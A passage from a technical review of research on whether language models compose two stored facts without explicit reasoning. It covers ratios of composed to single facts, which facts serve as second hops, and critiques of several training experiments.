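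Shared documents may also fail to teach composition because they supply the intermediate step. When the model predicts "Ashford" during training, Delia's name is already in the previous sentence. The model can retrieve her birthplace from that name, as with any single fact, without having to recall who Marcus's friend is. At test time the document is gone, and the model must retrieve both facts from its parameters. If the facts shared a prompt instead, the model could read both of them there when answering.

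Current models chain facts much better when they can read them in the prompt than when they must recall them. *ImplicitHop* (2026) reports tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron on chains of Wikidata facts with reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained the facts under invented names, along with 16 decoy chains that used the same relations, all three models scored at least 94% on questions with up to three hops. When they had to recall the facts from memory, they scored only 37% to 64% on two-hop questions and at most 12% on questions with four or more hops, although they knew every fact involved. The main difficulty for these models therefore lies in retrieving the facts in sequence.

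Two further tests would help separate association from composition in shared-document training. The first is to reverse the order of the facts, which should remove most of the gain if it comes from a link between Marcus and Ashford. The second is to put Delia's birthplace in Marcus's document and her employer in a separate document, and then ask where Marcus's friend works. A model would have a chance of answering if it had learned to go through Delia, but not if it had only linked Marcus to Ashford. The chains in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* give each bridge entity only one second-hop fact, so they cannot provide the second test. The gain is also not evidence that training on some shared documents helps with pairs that never shared one.

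This limits the method to pairs that the trainer can list in advance. Even the small graph that Zhang and colleagues used has 800,000 pairs that form a two-hop question. Larger documents would cover more pairs, but the results with extra chains suggest that putting more facts in a document reduces or removes the gain. If only a few hundred pairs matter, grouping them is feasible, but the trainer could also write out the composed facts, which does not depend on the model connecting two sentences.

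### One invented fact and one natural fact

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, the first version of their paper, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) argued from the early results that models can combine facts directly only if they have already seen those facts together. They suspected that successes with real-world questions also came from documents that contained both facts. They later revised this view because of an experiment in which only one of the two facts was invented.

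Balesni, Korbak and Evans made 17 small datasets, each with about 20 facts that link an invented person to a real entity. One fact is that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these facts alone, with no composed examples, and then asked it questions such as who created her favorite programming language. To answer, the model had to recall from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala.

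The models recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones. They answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions directly, averaged over 63 question types, and their loss was well below the loss on shuffled answers. Since the models lacked many of the natural facts, 20% understates their ability to combine what they knew. If all the correct answers came from questions where they knew both facts, they answered about 30% of those questions correctly. This is far better than the result with two invented facts, but still unreliable. Accuracy also varied widely by entity type.

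A stored association cannot explain most of this, because no training text connected Nadia with Odersky. Some names may have given hints about facts such as country of birth, but not about a preference for Scala. In one of the paper's examples, Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, where Virtanen is a common surname, so a model could guess the country without recalling the invented fact.

The half-invented experiment also used a different training procedure, with no paraphrases, 20 passes over each fact and a much lower learning rate. In preliminary tests, Balesni, Korbak and Evans found that none of these differences explained the failure with two invented facts, and they leave the contrast unexplained.

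The distinction between ID and OOD facts offers one explanation. Pretraining text may often have used "Martin Odersky created Scala" as a second hop, in sentences that described the language without naming it, whereas Nadia's preference appeared only as a single fact. If so, the question is of type OI, on which small transformers also succeed once they have enough composed examples. But Russ and Hay appear in no composed examples.

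The two experiments also differ in their bridge entities. The model already knows Scala from thousands of contexts, while Hay appears only in the fine-tuning data. So the failure may come from the unfamiliar bridge rather than from the two facts being new. A useful test would join two invented facts at a real entity, for example by teaching a model that Marcus's favorite city is Lisbon and that Lisbon's best baker is Delia.

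A model may also know a natural fact without being able to build on it. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support new inferences after fine-tuning, from inert ones, which a model can only recall. A fact's usefulness depended on how easily a linear map could read it from the model's hidden states before fine-tuning. This measure predicted generalization better than recall did, and it remained predictive after controlling for recall, the size of the relation and how often the subject appears. The study tested statistical inferences, such as extending an invented property from Paris to Munich, so the finding may not carry over to two-hop questions. If it does, it could explain part of the variation between types of question.

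### New facts as the first or second hop

*Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) tested new facts as both the first and the second hop by fine-tuning OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers. In the first-hop dataset, the model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and was asked what language people in his city speak. In the second-hop dataset, it learned that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and was asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

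They also repeated the fine-tuning with some layers frozen, so training could not change them. The table gives the average rank of the correct answer among the possible answers. An average rank of 0 means the correct answer was always the model's top choice, and random guessing among 20 answers would give 9.5.

| Frozen layers | New fact as first hop | New fact as second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
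| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

In the first three rows the model recalled the single facts perfectly, with a rank of 0.00, so a test of recall would miss the difference. The new fact worked as a first hop only if training could store it in the earlier layers, and as a second hop only if training could store it in the last eight layers. Zhang and colleagues found the same split between layers in their small transformer.

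The second-hop result is better than their IO results would suggest. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the correct answer close to the top, at an average rank of 1.80, although the new fact had never appeared in a composed example. Part of the difference may come from the measure, since that average allows many wrong top answers, which an accuracy score would count as failures. But Feng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning wrote new facts into both early and late layers, so a large pretrained model may get some of the second copy without special training. Freezing the first 24 layers improved the average rank to 0.50, perhaps because it forced more of the fact into the layers where a second hop needs it.

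These results depend on the learning rate. Feng and colleagues often saw composition only at certain learning rates and reported results for the most reliable ones. Recall can be perfect at a rate that gives no composition, so a trainer should choose the rate by testing two-hop questions on a separate set of facts.

Feng and colleagues explain how a model can use a newly learned fact by dividing the work among three groups of components. Informative components store the fact, upstream components turn the question into a query that retrieves it, and downstream components turn the result into the answer. When the question is what language John Doe speaks, the downstream components get from Tokyo to Japanese. Fine-tuning changes the informative components, but the other two groups must already exist. Feng and colleagues propose that these two groups develop during pretraining, when a model is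 trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. The model can then lower its loss by retrieving the stored fact and working out the consequence, instead of memorizing the consequence separately.

This predicts that facts should come before their consequences in training. To test it, Feng and colleagues assigned a random animal to each of a set of cities and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If John Doe dax Tokyo, and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe wug the tiger. They trained three copies of the model on the same statements, with the dax facts first, the wug consequences first, or both mixed together. They then taught each copy dax facts about new people and tested it on the wug consequences. The copy that had seen the consequences first did much worse than the other two, although all three had learned the training statements. The same pattern appeared in Llama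 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B. Mixing avoided the problem, so training doesn't need separate stages as long as the consequences don't all come before the facts behind them.

A second test examined what the model had learned from the consequences. Feng and colleagues trained a model on dax facts and then on their wug consequences, and recorded how the second stage changed its weights. They added this change to another copy of the model that had learned dax facts pairing the same people with different cities. This copy would give each person's old animal if the change held only memorized statements, and the new city's animal if it held a way of getting from cities to animals. The average rank of the new animal improved from 9.13 to 1.13. The rank of the old animal also improved, from 8.55 to 3.30, so the model had memorized some consequences too. As a control, they added the change from a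 model trained on the consequences without the dax facts, and the new animal's rank was 8.38.

The ordering test used new people but familiar cities, and the model had learned each city's animal only through the composed wug statements. The experiment therefore shows that composed examples can make new first-hop facts usable. It does not test a city whose animal the model has learned only as a single fact, which is the case where small transformers fail.

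## Adding composed examples: how many, and about which facts

Training on single facts alone produces few direct answers, so a natural next step is to train on all the single facts and add composed examples for some pairs of facts, such as "Marcus's friend was born in Ashford". If the model learns to combine facts in general, it can then answer questions about pairs that no example covers. The number of composed examples mainly affects how soon the model generalizes, and the choice of facts in them determines which questions it can learn to answer.

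### The ratio sets the speed of generalization

Wang and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers at several values of φ, the number of composed examples per ID fact, including 5.4, 7.2, 9, 12.6 and 18. At φ = 7.2, the model fitted over 99% of its training data after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on II questions never exceeded 9.2% during that time. That accuracy came close to 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. At φ = 18, the model reached 96.7% on II questions before it had finished fitting its training data, so the grokking delay had disappeared.

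The ratio φ mattered more than the amount of data. When Wang and colleagues changed the number of entities but kept φ at 9, the delay, measured in passes over the data, stayed about the same. Larger models needed fewer steps, and so did models with stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. When entity names had two tokens instead of one and many entities shared the same tokens, the delay was longer, but the models still generalized.

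Wang and colleagues explain the delay by comparing how much the model has to store. A model can fit its training data by memorizing every composed example as a separate fact. Or it can combine facts, which requires all single facts in the lower layers and a second copy, in the upper layers, of those that serve as second hops. With S single facts and φ × S composed examples, the two methods need

memorizing: S + φS facts

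combining: at most 2S facts

In a graph of 40,000 single facts, a ratio of 7.2 means the model must store 313,600 facts if it memorizes every answer, but at most 78,000 if it combines facts. The model memorizes first because that is quicker to learn, and weight decay then gradually favors combining because it requires less storage. A higher ratio widens this difference in storage, so the model switches to combining sooner.

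This suggests that more composed examples can replace long training. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) supports this for a transformer that shares parameters between layers. With enough single facts and composed examples, that model handled new facts as well as one that had gone through grokking.

Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, put the threshold for GPT-2-style models at about 3.6 for slow generalization and up to 18 for fast generalization, and stress that these numbers are approximate. They calculate the ratio separately for each relation because a relation can be rare in composed examples even when the average ratio is high.

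Many datasets cannot reach these ratios. Abramov and colleagues show that in a large random graph, the two-hop ratio cannot exceed the average number of facts per entity. If each person has only three facts, there are too few two-hop questions to reach 3.6. 2WikiMultiHopQA, a Wikipedia-based question set, starts at a ratio of about 0.5.

### What each role in a composed example teaches

Ye and colleagues kept the ratio at 7.2 and varied which facts appeared in which role. With the full training data, their model went through the same three stages as Zhang and colleagues' model: memorization, then success on II questions, and much later success on OI questions. It never learned to answer IO or OO questions, although some runs lasted three weeks. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 went through the same stages on the same data, but its accuracy on OI questions fluctuated widely.

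They then removed parts of the training data to see what each part contributed. A model trained only on composed examples still learned to answer II questions, but later. Composed examples can also teach a single fact that is missing from the data. Suppose the training text never states who Marcus's friend is, but says where this friend was born and works, and single facts give the same birthplace and workplace for Delia. In the equivalent test, the model could name the missing person, and it learned to do so at about the time it began to answer II questions.

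Success on OI questions was more sensitive to the makeup of the training data. The model reached the third stage when 80% of the single facts were ID, but not when 50% or 30% were, even though the number of composed examples per ID fact was the same. It also failed when the training data included the OOD single facts and the composed examples but not the ID single facts.

Ye and colleagues attribute the success on OI questions to the transformer processing text from left to right. "Marcus, friend" begins both the single fact and the two-hop question, so the hidden state after "friend" is identical in both. Training on the single fact makes this state represent Delia. If most facts are ID, the model gradually represents her in the same way whichever fact led to her, and the upper layers can then use that representation. This does not help with the second hop, because the single fact about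 Delia's birthplace begins with her name and the two-hop question does not.

This fits the earlier finding that the model fails on questions that use a fact as the second hop if no composed training example uses it that way. The failure occurred whether or not the training data stated the fact on its own, and accuracy on other questions did not change. Early in the second stage, the model was also more accurate on questions whose second-hop fact had appeared more often in that role.

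### The coverage rule and its cheapest solution

These results imply that a standard transformer trained from scratch can use a fact as the second hop of a new question only if that fact was the second hop of at least one composed training example. Each composed example has one second hop, so the trainer needs at least as many examples as there are facts to be used this way.

Suppose the training data describe three people:

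| Person | Friend | Neighbor | Birthplace | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Delia | Rosa | Benton | bakery |
| Delia | Rosa | Marcus | Ashford | library |
| Rosa | Marcus | Delia | Milford | shipyard |

The table holds 12 single facts. If users will ask only for the birthplace or employer of somebody's friend or neighbor, there are 12 possible two-hop questions, and six facts (three birthplaces and three employers) have to work as second hops. Six composed examples can cover them:

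- Marcus's friend was born in Ashford.
- Rosa's neighbor works at the library.
- Delia's friend was born in Milford.
- Marcus's neighbor works at the shipyard.
- Rosa's friend was born in Benton.
- Delia's neighbor works at the bakery.

The other six questions, such as "Where does Marcus's friend work?", are now all II questions. Five examples would not be enough. Without the first one, for instance, no example would use Delia's birthplace as a second hop, so the question about the birthplace of Rosa's neighbor would be an IO question. The question about the birthplace of Marcus's friend would be an OO question, because no other example uses the fact that Delia is his friend.

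In the graph of 40,000 facts, any fact can be a second hop, so full coverage takes 40,000 composed examples, a ratio of 1. If the examples are selected at random, a ratio of 7.2 leaves about 28 of the 38,000 ID facts without a second-hop example, and the ratio has to reach about 10.5 before only one is likely to be missing. When composed examples are limited, it is therefore better to choose the second hops deliberately.

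### Why one example per fact may be too few

Minimum coverage doesn't favor combining facts over memorizing the composed ones. In the example with three people, a model that memorizes stores 12 single facts plus 6 composed ones, or 18. A model that combines stores the 12 single facts plus second copies of 6 of them, also 18. The totals are always equal when each second-hop fact appears in exactly one composed example, so the model, which learns to memorize first, saves no storage by switching to combining.

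The six examples also give little evidence that "Marcus's friend" and "Rosa's neighbor" are the same person, because one appears only with a birthplace and the other only with an employer. If both appeared with the same birthplace, the model could start treating the two phrases as interchangeable.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, measured how much of this evidence a model needs. They trained GPT-2 models only on composed questions, using 50 tokens and randomly generated facts. For each test question, they counted the shared cases that supported the substitutions leading to its answer. With 5,000 training examples, every II question had at least one supporting shared case. But even with 10,000 examples and 50,000 passes over the data, questions with little support improved late or remained unreliable.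 Under a shorter training schedule, accuracy on II questions jumped from failure to complete success at around 20,000 examples, when each second-hop fact had appeared about 11 times on average.

A similar count shows that this evidence grows quickly in the graph that Wang and colleagues used. Each entity there has about 19 ID facts that can serve as second hops. If the trainer selects composed examples at random, two first-hop facts that lead to the same entity will share an average of φ² ÷ 19 second hops.

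| φ | Composed examples | Facts stored by memorizing | Most facts stored by combining | Second hops shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38,000 | 78,000 | 78,000 | 0.05 |
| 3.6 | 136,800 | 176,800 | 78,000 | 0.7 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 313,600 | 78,000 | 2.7 |
| 18 | 684,000 | 724,000 | 78,000 | 17 |

Doubling the ratio quadruples the evidence, and the number of entities makes no difference, in line with what Wang and colleagues observed. But with four times as many facts per entity, the trainer needs twice the ratio for the same overlap. Chang and colleagues found a related pattern in their task, where facts per entity increase with the number of tokens. The data required for full II accuracy grew as the number of tokens to the power 2.26, slightly faster than the number of facts, and models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters followed the same law. The count probably overstates what is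 necessary when the training data also include single facts, which name the bridge entity directly.

Accuracy can fall far below what coverage allows. In a more recent experiment, reported in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used the two-graph design, in which composed examples come from only one of two separate graphs, and drew two composed examples per single fact in that graph. At this ratio, random selection should leave about 14% of second-hop facts uncovered, so a model that made full use of its coverage could score around 86% on unseen questions from the same graph. A standard eight-layer transformer and two looped ones all stayed below 32% over 3,000 passes. One of Zhang and Chen's own looped designs reached at least 99% on the same examples after they changed the loss, so the number of examples needed also depends on the architecture and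 the loss.

### Measuring whether a model stores each fact twice

The coverage rule rests on the idea that a standard transformer needs a second copy of each second-hop fact. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, by Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, tested this idea without looking inside the model. Earlier research found that a fully trained transformer can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If this limit holds, the model size needed to learn a dataset indicates how many copies of each fact the model stores.

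The researchers invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people and gave each of them 17 randomly chosen relations to other people, such as mother or boss, and four properties, such as employer. Picking one person out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), so one person's 17 relations contain about 169 bits. The amount a model has to store depends on how it answers two-hop questions:

| Method of answering | Bits for one person's relations |
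|---|---|
| One store of facts, used for both hops | 169 |
| A separate store for each hop | 339 |
| Every two-hop answer memorized separately | 2,880 |

They trained small models, mostly with four layers, until the loss almost stopped falling. The loss, in bits, measures what a model still cannot predict, so subtracting it from the total information in the dataset gives the amount the model has learned. They made this calculation under each of the three assumptions and checked which result came closest to 2 bits per parameter. For direct answers, two separate stores fitted far better than the alternatives. When the models used a chain of thought, they learned more than they could have with two separate stores, and they approached the figure for a single store.

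This evidence supports the claim but does not prove it. Models trained just on single facts stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter, so the standard of comparison is uncertain, and results for 12-layer models were less consistent.

Tests on held-out questions mostly support the same conclusion. Johnston and colleagues withheld seven kinds of material from the composed examples, including people, relations, individual facts in either role, and complete questions. Without a chain of thought, the models generalized only to the complete questions, whose two facts had each appeared in the same role in other examples. They failed on facts never used as a second hop, as the rule predicts, but also on facts never used as a first hop, where Ye and colleagues' models had eventually succeeded.

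The format of the training text may explain the difference. In Ye and colleagues' three-token language, the model has to produce "Delia" immediately after "friend", which is also where it must represent her to answer a two-hop question. In Johnston and colleagues' English questions, the answer comes only after the question mark, so the hidden state at "friend" does not have to represent her. Their models were also small for the amount of data, which may have prevented the later stage of learning. Since ordinary sentences are more like the English format, a cautious trainer would include examples that use each fact in every role the model will need it for. This does not necessarily take more examples, since the six in the three-person example already use every friend and neighbor fact once as a first hop.

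Composed examples can also keep a model from learning the single facts. In other runs, Johnston and colleagues reduced the number of relations from 17 to 4 but still showed ten two-hop questions for every single-fact question, so each two-hop question appeared 2.5 times as often as each single fact. The models memorized two-hop answers, barely learned the single facts, and did not generalize at all. The change also lowered the maximum ratio of composed to single facts from 17 to 4, so the repetition may not be the only cause. The warning sign is single-fact accuracy that stays near guessing while the model improves on its composed training examples.

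Accuracy on held-out questions, split by the role of each fact, is a better guide to whether a model combines facts than looking for the bridge entity in its hidden states. Johnston and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the bridge entity and found it no easier to recover in models that combined facts than in models that memorized. Ye and colleagues could read it from ID facts 92% of the time while their model was still memorizing.

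### Why a higher ratio does not reach OOD second hops

Adding more composed examples about ID facts does not put any OOD fact into the upper layers, no matter how many are added. Wang and colleagues found zero accuracy on OO questions at every ratio they tried, even in a run of 2 million steps. In Zhang and Chen's experiment, the standard transformer never exceeded 1.2% accuracy on questions from the graph without composed examples, whether they trained it to predict every token or only the answers. They used a low ratio, so this result mainly shows that the failure persists in a newer design.

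A model can use OOD facts to answer a different kind of question. Wang and colleagues trained the same type of transformer to compare two people, for example to say whether Marcus is younger than Delia, given one fact about each person's age. After long training, it also succeeded on pairs of OOD facts. Because the question names both people, the model can look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers and compare them in the upper layers. It never has to start a lookup from an unnamed person, so one copy of each fact is enough.

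The ratio also bears on the fine-tuning failure in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, where it was only 0.5 (450 composed facts to 900 single facts). This is the minimum coverage, because each demonstrated birthplace serves as a second hop once. Memorizing would require storing 900 + 450 = 1,350 facts, and combining would require the same number, so training put little pressure on the models to learn to combine even the demonstrated facts.

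We don't know whether they did so, because the design has no II questions. Each demonstrated chain yields only one two-hop question, and that question was in the training data. Adding more chains would not raise the ratio either. Each person would need several relatives and several attributes, so that the same fact could appear in many combinations.

The low ratio is therefore a plausible reason why the models learned no general method, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The test questions used birthplaces that had never appeared as second hops, and small transformers fail on such facts even at a ratio of 18. Pretrained models may not always have this limitation, since Feng and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning made some new facts partly usable as second hops. Repeating the experiment with a ratio of 7 or more, and testing II questions separately from questions about held-out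 people, would distinguish the two causes. If the models passed the II questions but failed the questions about held-out people, the cause would be the missing second-hop examples. If they failed both, the ratio would still be too low or the training too short.

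## Writing composed facts into natural-language training text

The evidence for the coverage rule comes mostly from artificial languages in which a fact is three tokens long. With ordinary text, a trainer also has to decide how to word a composed fact, whether to name the bridge entity, and how much of the training text to devote to composed facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, by Karmim, Martí and colleagues, compares nine ways of making these choices. The best raised two-hop accuracy from 1% to 76%, but the models had probably read the answers to the test questions during pretraining.

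### Nine ways to add facts to the biographies

Karmim and colleagues invented 100,000 people and gave each of them the same six attributes that Allen-Zhu and Li used, plus one friend and one enemy. They split the people into two groups of 50,000 and chose each person's friend and enemy from that person's own group. The pretraining text included five reworded and shuffled biographies of every person. Composed statements covered only the first group, the exposed people.

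They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch. In the conditions with composed text, 30% of each batch was biographies and 70% was composed statements. They then fine-tuned the model on single-fact and two-hop questions about three quarters of the exposed people, and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed group. The model had to answer directly. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged.

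Marcus Halloway and Delia Crane are the paper's own illustration of the formats:

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Single fact, sentence | Marcus Halloway was born on June 14, 1967. |
| Single fact, triple | Marcus Halloway → birthday → June 14, 1967 |
| Implicit sentence | Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford. |
| Explicit sentence | Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford. |
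| Implicit triple | Marcus Halloway → friend.birthcity → Ashford |
| Explicit triple | Marcus Halloway → friend → Delia Crane → birthcity → Ashford |

Explicit formats name the bridge entity, while implicit ones omit it. Triples follow the Resource Description Framework, a standard for writing facts as data. The arrows stand for special tokens that label each part as an entity, a relation or a value.

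Karmim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model of the same size built from Llama 3's components. The next table gives both results, with the GPT-2 figure first. Two-hop accuracy covers only the exposed people whose questions were not used in fine-tuning.

| Text added to the biographies | Two-hop accuracy, exposed people | Single-fact recall, unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% / 2% | 97% / 95% |
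| Single-fact triples | 1% / 0% | 97% / 97% |
| Implicit sentences | 54% / 69% | 75% / 91% |
| Explicit sentences | 2% / 2% | 89% / 92% |
| Implicit triples | 71% / 77% | 40% / 99% |
| Explicit triples | 2% / 2% | 37% / 44% |
| Implicit and explicit triples | 69% / 74% | 48% / 56% |
| Implicit and explicit sentences | 68% / 58% | 79% / 95% |
| All four composed formats | 76% / 78% | 82% / 87% |
| All four, plus single-fact triples | 71% / 77% | 80% / 94% |

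For unexposed people, two-hop accuracy never rose above 2% in any condition with either model. Three-hop accuracy stayed at the same level for everybody.

Text that always named the bridge entity did not help the model answer directly. Karmim and colleagues point out that implicit text resembles the test questions, which also omit the bridge. More simply, the model can predict "Ashford" from Delia's name, as in a shared document, and the words about Marcus add nothing. After training on explicit text alone, GPT-2 scored only 2% even on the two-hop questions used in fine-tuning, so the problem was not a failure to generalize from some people to others.

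They also suggest that explicit statements help when the text contains implicit ones too. The results support this only for sentences in GPT-2, where adding explicit statements raised accuracy from 54% to 68%. In the Llama-style model, the same addition lowered accuracy from 69% to 58%, and with triples it lowered accuracy slightly in both models. Each mixture also halves the share of implicit text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the explicit statements. For a trainer who has to choose one format, an implicit one is the better choice. In the Llama-style model, implicit triples alone came within one point of the best mixture.

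### The test answers were probably in the pretraining text

The three-quarters to one-quarter split applies to the fine-tuning questions. Karmim and colleagues drew the composed pretraining text from the whole exposed group and describe no step that removed statements about the people in the test. If Marcus is in the test, the model never saw a fine-tuning question about his friend's birthplace, but it very likely read "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" during pretraining.

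The size of the training text supports this. Each exposed person has a friend and an enemy with eight facts each, which makes 16 composed facts per person and 800,000 in total. The biographies contain 60 million distinct tokens, and the condition with implicit sentences has 129.6 million. The extra 70 million tokens come to about 87 per composed fact, which is enough to state every fact several times but does not prove that the text includes them all.

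If the statements were there, the test measures new wording, the weakest of the six levels of novelty. The model could store the birthplace of Marcus's friend as one more attribute of Marcus. Fine-tuning on questions about some people would then teach it to answer the same questions about others, as it did for Allen-Zhu and Li's models. The implicit triple makes the birthplace especially easy to store this way, because "friend.birthcity" is already written as a single relation.

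Several of the results fit retrieval better than composition. Each exposed person has 16 composed facts and 8 single facts, so the composed-to-single ratio is at most 2, which is below Abramov and colleagues' threshold for even slow generalization. At a ratio of 2, Zhang and Chen's standard transformer did poorly on unseen questions even after roughly 3,000 passes over its data, compared with the roughly 300 passes Karmim and colleagues' model made over the text with implicit sentences. Karmim and colleagues describe a 70% share of composed text as a favorable setting for composition, but repeating a composed fact raises its share of the text without raising the ratio.

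The fine-tuning results support the same conclusion. LoRA reached 97% accuracy on the two-hop fine-tuning questions when the model had been pretrained on implicit triples, but only 1% when it had been pretrained on biographies alone. LoRA changes relatively few parameters, so it has limited capacity to store 600,000 new answers. It could succeed easily if the answers were already in the weights and the model only had to learn to produce them.

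In the condition with all four composed formats, GPT-2 named the right friend or enemy of a test person only 60% of the time, yet it correctly answered 76% of the two-hop questions, all of which need a friend or enemy as the first hop. The 60% is not a strict ceiling on two-hop accuracy, because a model may represent Delia well enough to look up her birthplace and still fail to write out her full name. But the difference is also hard to explain if all the answers went through the bridge.

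Karmim and colleagues also calculated two-hop accuracy on only the questions for which the model got both single facts right. If the model combined facts, its accuracy should be higher on these questions than on the full set. They report 60% for the mixture of four formats and 51% for implicit triples, both well below the overall figures. This result deserves less weight than the others because the paper's tables do not seem to share a scoring rule or a set of runs. Average single-fact recall for the four-format mixture is 99% in one table, but no attribute listed in another exceeds 95%.

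A cleaner experiment would remove some composed statements from pretraining while still using the facts behind them in other composed statements. For instance, if Delia is both Marcus's friend and Rosa's enemy, the text could include where Marcus's friend works and where Rosa's enemy was born, but never where Marcus's friend was born. Asking for his friend's birthplace would then be a true II question. Without such questions, the experiment only compares people whose composed facts the model had probably read with people about whom it had read no composed facts.

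This also weakens the paper's main conclusion, that latent composition requires composed text about the person. The failure on unexposed people is well supported, since the model recalled 97% of their single facts when the pretraining text was biographies alone. But it shows only that these formats did not help the model combine facts about new people. Venuto and Venuto obtained correct answers to OO questions without composed examples of the facts involved, by changing the rest of the training data.

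Retrieval is good enough if the trainer only wants to make known combinations available. The experiment suggests that a small model can hold several hundred thousand composed facts, and that questions about some people make the stored answers for others accessible. But the trainer must list every combination in advance and rewrite the affected statements whenever a fact changes. If Delia changes employers, for example, the trainer must write a new statement for everyone who counts her as a friend or an enemy.

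### Why naming the bridge failed here but not in a shared document

An explicit sentence and a shared document look alike. Both mention Marcus, then Delia, then Ashford, in that order. Yet Llama 3 8B gave some correct direct answers after training on shared documents, and neither of Karmim and colleagues' models did after training on explicit text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* differs from their experiment in many respects, any of which could matter:

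| | Shared documents | Explicit sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B, already pretrained | 124 million parameters, trained from scratch |
| Number of composed facts | 693 | 800,000 |
| Cities connected with the first person | One | Up to six |
| Other statements of the second fact | Apparently none | Five biographies of the bridge entity |
| Form of the text | Questions and answers | Statements |
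| Practice with direct two-hop answers | Mixed in with the facts | After pretraining |
| Weights changed during that practice | All layers | Added LoRA matrices |

If the success with shared documents came from association between names, the number of cities matters. Russ appears with only one town, but Marcus appears with his own cities of birth and work and those of his friend and his enemy, so association alone cannot identify the right city.

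That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that had learned only which values go with Marcus could still guess among three birthdays or six cities. Such guesses would be right about a quarter of the time across all 16 kinds of two-hop question. The model scored 2%, so it either never formed these associations or could not use them after fine-tuning.

The associations might fail to form because the biographies are separate. Delia's birthplace appears in five texts about her that never mention Marcus, and the model trains on these hundreds of times. Once it has learned to predict Ashford from her name, it has nothing left to learn from an explicit sentence about Marcus and Delia. In a shared document, Russ's name is always present when the model learns where Hay was born, so a link between Russ and the town can form.

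Two inexpensive experiments would narrow this down. One would remove Delia's birthplace from her own biographies, so that the model could learn it only from explicit sentences about other people. The other would mix direct two-hop questions into pretraining instead of saving them for fine-tuning. If the model answered directly in the first experiment, that would also show the drawback of relying on shared documents, because a trainer normally wants the model to recall Delia's birthplace from her name alone.

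### The cost in single-fact recall

Training on composed text can weaken a model's recall of the single facts that composition depends on. GPT-2's recall of single facts about unexposed people, who appeared only in biographies, fell from 97% to 40% with implicit triples and to 37% with explicit ones. Recall for the exposed test group never fell below 83%.

Karmim and colleagues attribute the loss to dilution, since biographies made up only 30% of each batch. Dilution may explain part of the loss, but biographies had the same share in every condition with composed text, while recall ranged from 37% to 89%. The model also made about 200 passes over the biographies. The Llama-style model recalled 99% of the single facts about unexposed people after training on implicit triples in the same proportion, although its pretraining was shorter.

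Some of the loss may come from fine-tuning, which used only questions about exposed people. When Karmim and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a model pretrained on biographies alone, it learned 99% of the two-hop answers for exposed people, but its single-fact recall for the unexposed group dropped to 1%. LoRA limits such forgetting but may not prevent it. They chose the best LoRA size for each condition with GPT-2 but always used the smallest with the Llama-style model, which could explain part of the difference between the two models. To separate the causes, a trainer could measure recall right after pretraining, by having the model complete sentences from the biographies, and again after fine-tuning.

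Adding composed facts to the training text reduces recall of names the most. In the exposed test group, adding all four composed formats lowered recall of birthdays from 92% to 88%, but recall of friends from 86% to 60%. Karmim and colleagues explain that a friend is one person among 100,000, many of whom share a first name, whereas most attributes come from a short list of values. This loss matters for a method meant to improve composition, because the friend is the bridge entity. An average over all attributes hides the loss, so recall of bridge entities should be scored separately.

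The paper tests only one proportion of composed text per condition, so 30/70 is not a recommendation. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the proportion under a fixed training budget in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*. They trained a one-layer transformer on a world of 64 entities and 8 relations. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some facts in longer chains. On test chains with at least one fact that had not appeared in a training chain, training on a mixture of single facts and chains worked better than training on either alone.

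The best share of single-fact examples generally rose with the length of the chains, and it also rose with the share of facts the chains covered. Huang and colleagues' chains include every intermediate step, so their proportions do not apply to direct answers. Trying several proportions is still advisable, as is trying them again after changing the chain length or the number of facts covered.

### Raising the ratio with generated facts

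Karmim and colleagues could generate as many people as they liked, but real data contains a fixed and often sparse set of facts. Abramov and colleagues deal with this case in *Grokking in the Wild*, starting from 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose ratio of composed to single facts is about 0.5.

Writing out more of the existing combinations is not enough, because the number of facts per entity limits the ratio. To see why, suppose there are N entities with d facts each, and every fact leads to another entity in the set. There are N × d single facts, and each can continue in d ways, so

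largest possible ratio = (N × d × d) ÷ (N × d) = d

With 1,000 people and three facts about each, 3,000 single facts give at most 9,000 composed ones, a ratio of 3. Adding another 1,000 people with three facts each would double both numbers and leave the ratio at 3. Adding two more facts about each of the original people would give 5,000 single facts and up to 25,000 composed ones, a ratio of 5. To raise the ratio, new facts therefore have to make the graph denser and lead to entities that have facts of their own. Birthdays do not lead to such entities, which is why Karmim and colleagues got a ratio of only 2 from eight facts per person.

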